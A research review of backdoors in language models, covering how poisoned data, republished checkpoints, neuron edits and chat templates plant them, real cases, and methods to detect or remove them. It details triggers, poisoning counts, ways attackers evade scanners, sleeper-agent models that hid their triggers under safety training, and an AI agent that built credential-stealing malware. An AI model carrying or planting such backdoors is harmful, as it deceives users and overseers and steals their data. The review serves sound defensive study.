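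That test used a rare string as the trigger. With 200 times as much poison, the rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts, while a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests worked on 92.7%. But a prompt counted toward the 92.7% if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, so the backdoor could have fired much less often than that figure suggests. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a backdoor that fired on just 8% of attempts would get about the same score.

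In fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples in a training set of about 550 were enough to backdoor a small classifier.

| Behaviour | Training stage | Poisoned examples | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Fine-tuning | 23 | Over 90% success | *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* |
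| Negative tone about Joe Biden | Instruction tuning | 52 | 40% of answers negative | Yan and colleagues |
| Gibberish | Pre-training | 250 | Success at every model size | Souly and colleagues |
| Hidden tool call | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Most versions with enough clean data learned it | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Fixed command | Pre-training, then clean post-training | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts each | Hu and colleagues |

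In instruction tuning, 250 poisoned examples would probably be plenty to slant a model's answers. An experiment in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) produced a measurable political tilt with 200 poisoned answers among 20,000. But the number needed depends on the method. When Draganov and colleagues passed on a preference through seemingly unrelated answers, the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples.

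When the trigger is a name, the effect of poisoning pre-training data probably depends on how often that name appears in clean text. A special string hardly ever does, so clean documents don't counteract the poisoned ones. A president's name appears in an enormous number of clean documents, which would dilute the slant as ordinary answers about Biden did in Yan and colleagues' tests. A few hundred slanted documents about a president would probably have no effect, but the same number might be most of what the training data contains about a new company or a local candidate.

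A few hundred documents might be enough to plant a single false claim about an obscure subject, because a claim prepared in advance is close to a fixed phrase. There is much less reason to expect so few to be enough for a backdoor that changes a different number in every article. Hu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether poisoned pre-training can durably plant any behaviour more complicated than a memorised string. The 250-document study is good evidence that a huge training set does not protect a model by diluting the poison, but its figure of 250 is for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish.

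### Shared datasets and republished models

An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data depends less on luck, because a developer who adopts a dataset usually trains on most of it. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write training examples, but add that researchers have not studied well how feasible this is. A fine-tuning set is small enough for people to check at least part of it, but they may miss a slant if each answer looks reasonable by itself.

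The damage can go beyond text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how coding agents can be made to run an attacker's code by poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters.

Attackers can distribute such a checkpoint themselves. Hobbyists and companies often republish popular models, for example in compressed form or with the safety training removed, so an unfamiliar uploader doesn't stand out. Making a backdoored copy is also cheap. In Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, a team fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model to misbehave when given a trigger phrase. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 backdooring a 7-billion-parameter model. When connected to a coding agent, the model worked normally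 until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.

The malware scanners on model-sharing sites are little help here because a backdoored model does not execute malicious code, as Microsoft explains in *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduces a scanner for backdoors. The original developer might notice a copycat name. A user can compare the copy with the original, but a fine-tuned model is supposed to be different, so a difference does not prove that the copy has a backdoor.

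### Editing a few neurons

An attacker who can overwrite a stored model can add a backdoor without any training. Trodet (2025) warned in *LLM Poisoning* that tiny edits to the weights could plant one. In November 2026, Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos presented a method called Lazarus in *Lazare, veni foras*. Lazarus changes neurons that are almost never active so that they detect a trigger and force the model to write a command.

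Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to plant a backdoor. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in an agent model with 8 billion parameters. The agent worked normally on a programming task for three turns. Then it received a common error message and tried to download and run outside code. Papailiopoulos had asked Anthropic's Claude to investigate whether such an attack was possible, and Claude worked out much of the method by itself.

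Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that an attacker could get the access needed to edit a model's weights through a compromised account, storage system or development pipeline. A company is therefore at risk even if it uses only models it trained itself. But such a company also has the best chance of noticing the edit, because comparing the weights with the originals reveals it.

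Lazarus is better suited to producing commands than opinions. Each altered neuron forces one token into the output, so a handful of them can produce a short, fixed text, but a slanted summary has no fixed tokens to force.

### What has turned up outside research

As of early December 2026, a web search and a search of recent news had found no confirmed case of a real attacker planting a backdoor in a model's weights. They found demonstrations, ordinary malware and an attack through chat templates, the formatting code that comes with a model. The searches could easily have missed a case described only in a court file or a security company's private bulletin, but a confirmed attack on a widely used model would probably have made the news.

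| Case | Type | Hidden trigger | Was harm intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Demonstration | No | No |
| Lazarus, 2026 | Demonstration | Yes | No |
| Chat templates on Hugging Face, 2026 | Real attack, with no known change to the weights | In three of five models | Yes |
| Fake Llama model, 2026 | Real attack with ordinary malware | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Unexplained behaviour | Possibly | No evidence of it |

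Mithril Security put PoisonGPT, a model with an altered fact about the first man on the Moon, on a public site as a demonstration, and its false answer had no trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* nevertheless cites the model as proof that backdoors have already appeared in the wild.

The chat-template attack is the closest known case to a real backdoor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two separate campaigns. Two of the models, with 1,946 downloads, carried a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Their templates had no trigger and made every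 reply begin with a command that would start the program. The other three, with 482 downloads, contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a common opening for a question. Such a common trigger would fire constantly, so these attackers apparently cared more about infecting computers quickly than about staying hidden.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* had demonstrated this kind of attack nine months earlier, and its test models passed every automated security scan on the largest model-sharing site. The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title is the number of downloads. Some people may never have run the model they downloaded, and the script could run only if an agent had permission to execute commands. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face disabled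 the models, although a copy of one remained available on another site.

In the five malicious repositories found among more than three million, the attackers had hidden their instructions and malware outside the weights, where software can search for them. The count therefore doesn't show how many models have a backdoor in the weights themselves.

### Insecure code about Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes behaviour that resembles a backdoor, without proof that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, on 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant details to the system prompt, such as who the code was for and where they were based. Without such details, 19% of the model's programs were vulnerable to attack. When the prompt mentioned an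 industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities.

CrowdStrike's figure of almost 50% is the increase relative to the starting rate, a difference of about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each task five times, producing 250 programs per version. With the Tibet prompt, 68 programs were vulnerable, about 20 more than the starting rate would predict. With so many versions, a few could differ by that much by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, since the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong, all politically sensitive in China. Another language model scored the programs, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in a sample of 85 that a person had also scored.

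CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have led the model to associate these groups with bad things in general. Researchers call this kind of unintended spread emergent misalignment. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. DeepSeek may well have intended the refusals but not the vulnerabilities, though tests of a model's output can't reveal what its developer intended.

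A smaller model, based on Llama and trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed an even stronger bias. A conditional flaw can apparently pass from one model to another through training data, even if nobody planned it.

### Why are there no confirmed cases?

Perhaps attackers have easier options. To hijack an agent, they can put a prompt injection on a web page without waiting for a developer to train a model on poisoned text. Propagandists can ask an ordinary assistant to write slanted articles or publish an openly partisan model. Thieves can use ordinary malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which an AI agent uploaded a supposed Llama model whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. The security company JFrog found no sign of real victims, and Hugging Face disabled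 all 13 repositories the same day.

If $50 is enough to make a backdoored model, attackers are probably deterred by the poor return rather than the cost. A thief can sell stolen credentials within hours, but a slanted summary is useful only to someone who wants to influence opinion and is prepared to wait.

The other possibility is that backdoors exist and nobody has found them. A backdoor that works as intended is hard to discover, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Suppose there are n backdoored models in use, and each has an independent probability d of being exposed in public. The probability that there would be no report at all is:

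(1 − d)ⁿ

If each backdoored model had a 50% chance of being reported, ten of them would produce at least one report 99.9% of the time. If the chance were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that a hundred such models produced no reports.

The true value of d is unknown, but it must depend on the harm. An agent that uploads passwords leaves traces in network logs, and its victims have a reason to investigate, so the lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such backdoors are rare. A wrong number or an unfriendly tone looks like an ordinary error, so the lack of cases is very weak evidence that backdoors producing false facts or slanted opinions are rare. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus, but this is only one method, and Microsoft had just published it.

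Each explanation may be right for a different kind of attacker. Criminals who want quick money already publish malicious models, and they have little reason to tamper with the weights while templates and ordinary malware still work. A government or company that wanted to shift opinion over several years would have more use for a hidden slant and be much less likely to get caught.

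## Can a backdoor be found before a model is used?

A tester's options for finding a backdoor depend on what they can access. A developer who trains a model can inspect the training data. Someone who downloads a finished model has its parameters but usually not its training data, and a customer of an online service can only send inputs and read the replies.

### Filtering the training data

Yan and colleagues tested a filter that removes low-quality training examples. ChatGPT rated each response from 0 to 5 for how accurately it answered its request, and the filter kept only high-scoring examples. This should work against virtual prompt injection because the attacker deletes the instruction that produced the slant, which leaves a response that doesn't quite fit its request.

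The filter cut Alpaca's training data from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. The table shows roughly how many of the 520 poisoned examples remained, based on the dataset sizes and poisoning rates in the paper. The second column shows how much the slanting instruction lowered GPT-4's quality ratings (out of 10) for text-davinci-003, the model that wrote the poisoned responses.

| Slant | Drop in quality | Poisoned examples left | Poisoning rate after filtering |
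|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Negative about Biden | 2.1 | 14 | 0.15% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Biden | 0.6 | 106 | 1.14% |

In the first three cases, the backdoor's effect fell to about the level of a clean model. In the other three, it weakened but didn't disappear. The filter did worst on praise of Biden, where it removed about 80% of the poisoned examples and 82% of the clean ones, which is no better than deleting examples at random.

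More poisoned examples get through filtering when the slant does little to lower the quality of the text. ChatGPT was judging accuracy, and a flattering answer about a president can be accurate. An attacker can also check the examples before the defender does. The AI agent in *AutoBackdoor* revises or discards poisoned examples that read badly. The data that Draganov and colleagues used to pass on a preference contained no visible sign of that preference.

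A false claim such as "McDonald's is a famous AI company" should be easier to filter out, because a judge can recognise it without other information. A wrong number in a training summary is harder to catch, since even the best checkers of late 2026 miss many such errors.

Losing four fifths of the data may not matter much, because other researchers have trained good assistants on small sets of high-quality examples. A judge model newer than the 2023 ChatGPT would probably catch more poisoned examples, but attackers can use newer models too.

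### Testing suspicious names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test for model spinning that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. The tester lists possible triggers, such as company names, and inserts each one into many test articles. The model summarizes every article with and without the trigger. Another program converts the summaries into vectors that represent their meaning, and the tester calculates the average distance between the vectors for each article's two summaries.

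Any inserted name will change some summaries a little, so the test looks for names that change them unusually much:

anomaly index = (x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the average distance for one name, and M is the median for all the names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between each name's distance and M. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations.

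Suppose five names have distances of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.60. The median is 0.22 and the MAD is 0.02, so the last name has an index of about 12.8. Yet it is only two standard deviations above the mean, because the extreme value inflates both the mean and the standard deviation but barely changes the median or the MAD.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treated any name with an index above 2.24 as a likely trigger. They tested three spun models whose trigger was "Twitter", using a list of 40 large companies. The test identified the trigger, but "Facebook" also had a high index, probably because the two names have similar meanings.

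They interpret the threshold as meaning that a flagged name has a 97.5% probability of being an outlier, which makes the test sound more reliable than it is. If the distances for harmless names follow a normal distribution, about one name in 80 will exceed the threshold of 2.24 by chance. With 40 names, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will exceed it even in a clean model. A flagged name is therefore a good reason to read the summaries, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

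The main limitation is that the tester has to suspect the right word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that this is often feasible, since propaganda usually targets names. A company could easily check its own name and those of its rivals. Checking every politician and product would take a lot of computation, because testing just 40 names on all 11,332 BBC test articles requires more than 450,000 summaries. Testing a list of names also won't reveal a trigger such as input length.

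The test is probably better at detecting slant than false facts, because changing one number in a summary hardly changes its vector. It also suits summaries better than answers to questions, because replacing the name in "Who is Joe Biden?" should change the whole answer.

An attacker could try to avoid detection by training the model to write similar summaries with and without the trigger, but this conflicts with the purpose of the attack. The spin disappeared at the setting that best preserved triggered summaries, where 40.8% of them were positive, compared with 41.2% for the clean model.

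### Getting a model to reveal its poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts training data from a model and searches it for a trigger, without needing a list of suspicious words.

A chat model's training examples have a short marker before each user message. The scanner gives the model only this marker, so the model writes what a user might have written, which is often a training example it has memorised. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its words. In the experiments, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average, depending on the model and backdoor.

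Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that occur in at least a third of a group, a technique biologists also use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner joins overlapping pieces, keeps those from the largest group, and cuts them into candidate strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary requests p and calculates:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

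A low total is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signals:

- L_attn measures attention, which is how strongly the model uses one token while it processes another. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the request make little use of the trigger's tokens.
- L_ent measures entropy, or how unpredictable the model's next word is. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence brings entropy close to zero.
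- L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. A trigger makes the normal answer much less likely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To look for a fixed output, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. If the candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. To look for insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

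| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean, checked for a fixed output | 13 | 0 |

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. When the scanner missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, either the trigger was not among the candidates, or pieces of the attacker's sentence had lower totals and pushed the trigger out of the top ten.

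There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. Hugging Face has more than three million public repositories, so scanning them all would produce over 30,000 false alarms even at a 1% rate.

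Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false alarm rate for insecure code. In one of the five detections, the scanner found a fragment of code that did not resemble the real trigger. The researchers count this fragment as a working substitute for the trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code.

### Would the scanner find a slanted opinion?

Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted their scanner to each of their two backdoors, although they say it needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. They gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed-sentence backdoor and to attention for the insecure-code one, and they used a different final test for each. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to try several versions, and neither existing version tests for slant or false facts.

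Suppose a backdoor makes a model slightly more negative when a politician's name appears. If the model had memorised its poisoned examples, the name might turn up often enough in the leaked text to be flagged as a possible trigger. But the other signals would probably be weak. The model has to use the name to answer a question about the politician, so attention to it would look normal. A slanted answer is no more predictable than a balanced one, and slanted answers to different questions don't resemble each other.

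A tester could measure sentiment instead of similarity, since Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for other scoring methods. But the tester would then have to guess the kind of harm in advance, and even clean models write more negatively about some politicians than others. To catch a backdoor that changes one number in each article, the final test would have to check summaries against their sources.

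The model may not leak its poisoned examples. In the fixed-sentence experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, and all of the poisoned ones had the same trigger and response. Yan and colleagues slanted a model with 52 varied examples among 52,000, so that model is much less likely to have memorised any of them.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking method on a model whose trigger was a combination of topic and tone. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. They did not run the complete scanner, but that scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

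Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and has more difficulty when the response varies. It also needs the model's parameters, so customers of an online service can't use it. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

### Searching for the attacker's sentence

In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues proposed searching for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Trying every possible output is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens.

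BAIT makes the search manageable by using a side effect of training. A model trained to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns which word follows which in that sentence. Given the first word, the model tends to write the rest, even without the trigger.

BAIT therefore takes about 20 ordinary requests and tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer. For each one, it looks for the next token with the highest average probability across all the requests:

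average probability of token v = (1/N) · Σ P(v | request i, answer so far)

In a clean model, the continuations soon diverge, because a recipe and a news report use different words. If one sequence remains very probable whatever the request, BAIT reports it as a likely backdoor. BAIT follows several of the most probable tokens at each step so that a small error doesn't make it lose the right sequence. It drops sequences that become too uncertain. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its parameters.

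Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. It does not measure the share of backdoors that BAIT catches, which depends on the threshold the tester sets.

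BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own fixed-sentence models. They report that it detected 43% of backdoors in a small Qwen model, 77% in Llama 3.1 8B and 92% in Phi-4-mini, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their own scanner. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's rates correspond to 3 out of 7, 10 out of 13 and 12 out of 13, but there were only 6 or 12 backdoored models of each type. On a small Gemma model, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

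BAIT mainly targets backdoors that always produce the same response. It might find one that makes a model repeat a false claim in the same words, but probably not one that makes it give a slanted opinion or a different wrong number for each article.

### Tests on a length trigger

Wen and colleagues tested BAIT and two older defences on their length-triggered backdoor. They used the news classifier with the 90-token threshold, so the results may not apply to the version that leaks system prompts.

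BAIT did not flag the backdoored classifiers. It either found no suspicious output or reported an unrelated one. A likely cause is that the attacker's output was a single category name, which gives BAIT no sequence of words to follow. BAIT might do better on the prompt-leaking backdoor, which begins every leak with the same announcement. Wen and colleagues see BAIT's failure on the classifiers as evidence that existing defences overlook length triggers, but BAIT searches only for outputs, so the kind of trigger shouldn't matter much.

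ONION, a filter for the model's inputs, deletes words that make a text look unnatural. It can remove a rare string inserted as a trigger, but when the trigger is the text's length, there is no odd word to delete. Wen and colleagues tested it on articles averaging 100 tokens, where the attack had succeeded every time without the filter. At its most aggressive setting, ONION shortened the articles to an average of 89.9 tokens, and the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The success rate fell only because some articles were now shorter than the length that triggers the backdoor.

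STRIP mixes unrelated text into an input and checks whether the model's answer changes. A clean model's answers should vary with the added text. If a trigger is present, the model should keep giving the attacker's answer. STRIP measures this variation as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i. H is 1.39 when four categories are equally likely and 0 when the model always chooses the same one. Wen and colleagues tested 50 articles in each length range, with 15 altered copies of each.

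| Original length in tokens | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

All of the original articles were below the 90-token threshold that activated the backdoor. STRIP added about 60 tokens to each, which took a 65-token article well past the threshold but left a 25-token article just below it. STRIP exposed the backdoor only when it made the input long enough. If the trigger were instead one exact length, the added text could push the input past that length and hide the backdoor.

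Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who knows about length triggers can test for them by writing similar inputs of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. This would be easy with their prompt-leaking model, which revealed its system prompt in every trial once the input reached 67 tokens. Even if the trigger were one exact length, trying every length up to a few hundred tokens would take only a few hundred requests. The test would still miss a backdoor that requires both a certain length and a secret string.

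### Training a model to name its trigger

Another approach is to train a suspect model to describe its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware*, first released in October 2025, does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates different answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model reasons about its own bad behaviour and gradually identifies which trigger could have caused it. The paper also proposes two defences that use the recovered trigger.

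Searching for a backdoor's trigger requires some way to recognise the bad behaviour, because a proposed trigger is tested by checking whether it causes that behaviour. This is simple if the model writes obviously harmful text. If the model only becomes a little less friendly about one company, the tester would first have to notice the slant, and by then would probably know the trigger.

Even when the tester knows the bad behaviour, a trigger based on meaning can be hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as "the year is 2028", which a user can express in many ways. They searched for changes to a model's internal state that would produce the known behaviour, then compared those changes with concepts they could identify in the model. The method worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

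### Comparing the model with a close copy

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The tester trains a public model, believed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on about 10,000 ordinary requests. These requests are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trained model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

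The tester then gives both models a wider range of requests and measures how far their activations differ:

difference(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cos(activations of the copy, activations of the suspect)]

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a large total means the suspect model is processing request x in a way the copy didn't learn. Nobody has to read or judge the suspect model's answers.

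In one experiment, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten requests. Ordinary requests about Harry Potter and expressions of obsession with other fictional series both stood out clearly, even though neither activated the backdoor. A tester could therefore get a good idea of the trigger without entering it.

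Another of the researchers' backdoors made the model favour redistribution of wealth, but only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method scored 0.62 for how well it ranked the relevant groups, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.31. But the gap between real triggers and near misses was smaller for this model than for the other seven backdoored models.

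This method has the best evidence so far of detecting a backdoor that slants opinions. The tester still has a lot of work to do, because the method ranks groups of requests without determining whether the model has a backdoor, and some group will rank first even for a clean model. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers, and all the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method is not expected to find an arbitrary secret string from ordinary requests.

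Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. They conclude that this ruins the backdoor, because its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. But in the version with a 48% success rate, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so a tester who read only the top ten would miss it. This version also fired on 8% of requests that should not have activated it. It might work too poorly for stealing passwords but well enough for shifting opinion, since Yan and colleagues' backdoor made only 44.5% of answers about Biden negative.

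## Can a backdoor be removed, or its damage limited?

An owner who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but that is a large loss if training took months or no trustworthy replacement exists. The owner can instead retrain the model until the backdoor is gone, correct its output as it writes, or set up the application so that a backdoored model can do little harm.

### Does ordinary retraining remove it?

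Many owners fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Training changes a model only in response to its errors on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the backdoored behaviour never occurs during training, so it is never corrected. The backdoor may still fade as a side effect of other changes to the parameters behind it.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write code with deliberate security flaws when the prompt contained a trigger, then applied the standard safety training of the time. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train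 it to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models looked safer than they were, because they behaved well on the developers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

Later tests had mixed results. Wen and colleagues planted their prompt-stealing backdoor in a model using coding data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted news almost as well as one fine-tuned from a clean model (91.55% against 91.68%), so testing it on that task would not have revealed the backdoor. An attacker who can make five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

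This test may make retraining look more effective than it is. The trigger was any input of at least 64 tokens, and the news dataset includes articles longer than that, so the fine-tuning data probably included many triggered inputs paired with normal answers. If the trigger were instead an attacker's secret string, a fine-tuning set would almost never include it by accident.

The content of the new data seems to matter a lot. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five poisoned models on 2,000 clean conversations. They also tried pruning, which zeroes the parameters that seem least important. The table shows attack success rates.

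| Poisoned behaviour | Untreated | Fine-tuned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tone about Joe Biden | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| Fixed line added to Python code | 45% | 38% | 0% |
| Mention of McDonald's | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful answer in a single exchange | 77% | 12% | 83% |
| Harmful answer later in a conversation | 65% | 76% | 21% |

The model that promoted McDonald's did so in answers to everyday questions, including one about polygons. The clean conversations used for further training answered such questions without the promotion, and the habit disappeared. Those conversations probably contained little about Biden, and most of the slant against him survived. The clean data also included 200 examples from a harmlessness dataset, which may explain the improvement on single-turn harmful requests.

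Pruning removed more of the slant but made the models much worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation quality out of 10, the Biden model fell from 5.08 to 3.20 and the McDonald's model from 6.10 to 2.20.

An owner who suspects that a backdoor targets a particular topic can do better than general fine-tuning by adding balanced training examples about that topic, as Yan and colleagues did when they weakened their Biden backdoor. If the owner has no topic in mind, they need another way to make the hidden behaviour appear during training.

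### Planting a second backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, from June 2026, proposes an indirect way to disable an unknown backdoor. The model's owner plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, this training should disable the unknown one too.

To find out whether backdoors share machinery, the researchers measured how a trigger t changes a model's activations h at each layer ℓ:

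change(t, ℓ) = average over inputs x of [h(x with t, ℓ) − h(x, ℓ)]

They compared the changes for different triggers by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. All the backdoors compared made the model answer harmful requests. For two triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted strings, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different kinds, such as a string and a writing style, it was often 0.6 to 0.8.

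To check whether the activations were similar only because the answers were, the researchers used prompts on which two triggers led to clearly different answers. The similarity remained high, but only 4 of their 99 prompts met that condition, so the researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence.

The defence itself takes two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. The owner trains the model on a few hundred examples in which the dummy trigger leads to the harmful behaviour.
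2. The owner trains it on a similar number in which the same trigger leads to a normal response.

The second round can work where ordinary fine-tuning fails because the dummy trigger switches the bad behaviour on, so training has an error to correct.

On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this procedure cut the success rate of backdoors for harmful requests from 55–93% to at most 7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left it at 24–88% on the only model used to compare the two methods. The procedure took less than nine minutes on a single graphics processor. It also worked on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and on models with three unknown backdoors at once.

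### What the dummy removes, and what it costs

The paper also tests the method on a negative-sentiment backdoor in Mistral 7B. The attack's success rates fell from between 93.5% and 100% to at most 3%. But this backdoor put the same short insult in front of every answer, so the result shows that the method can remove a fixed phrase. It is weak evidence that the method would work against a backdoor that makes a model slightly harsher about one politician.

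A test on maths problems more closely resembles inserting false facts, because the backdoored model had to give a wrong answer that varied with the question. The table shows the share of 200 problems that each model solved before and after the second round of training.

| Model | With unknown trigger, before | With unknown trigger, after | No trigger, before | No trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
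| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 46.0% | 53.5% | 45.5% |

The trigger no longer made the models fail. However, the second round used 747 maths problems with correct solutions, and the researchers did not report what ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems would have achieved, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the dummy backdoor. Protecting summaries in the same way would require several hundred articles with summaries known to be accurate.

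The defense reduced ordinary response quality mainly in Mistral. When the owner treated a finished model, Mistral's MT-Bench score fell by roughly one seventh in the insult test, from about 4.6 to between 3.9 and 4.0. In the tests on harmful requests, the scores of Llama and Qwen dropped little or not at all when the dummy trigger was a single word. When it was biblical style, though, Qwen's score fell from 5.22 to 4.38 in one case. The drop was usually smaller when the owner trained the model and included the dummy examples from the start.

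The method also requires the owner to know what the hidden backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor produced insults and the hidden one produced harmful answers, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but did not fall on Mistral. The owner may not be able to learn what the backdoor does from existing scanners. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study, reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

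The researchers suggest planting several dummies for different kinds of harm, though this would take more computation and might lower quality. For slanted opinions, the owner might have to guess the topic as well as the tone, since there is no evidence yet that a dummy directed at a company would remove a slant against a politician. An attacker who knows about the defence might also design a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way, a possibility the paper does not test.

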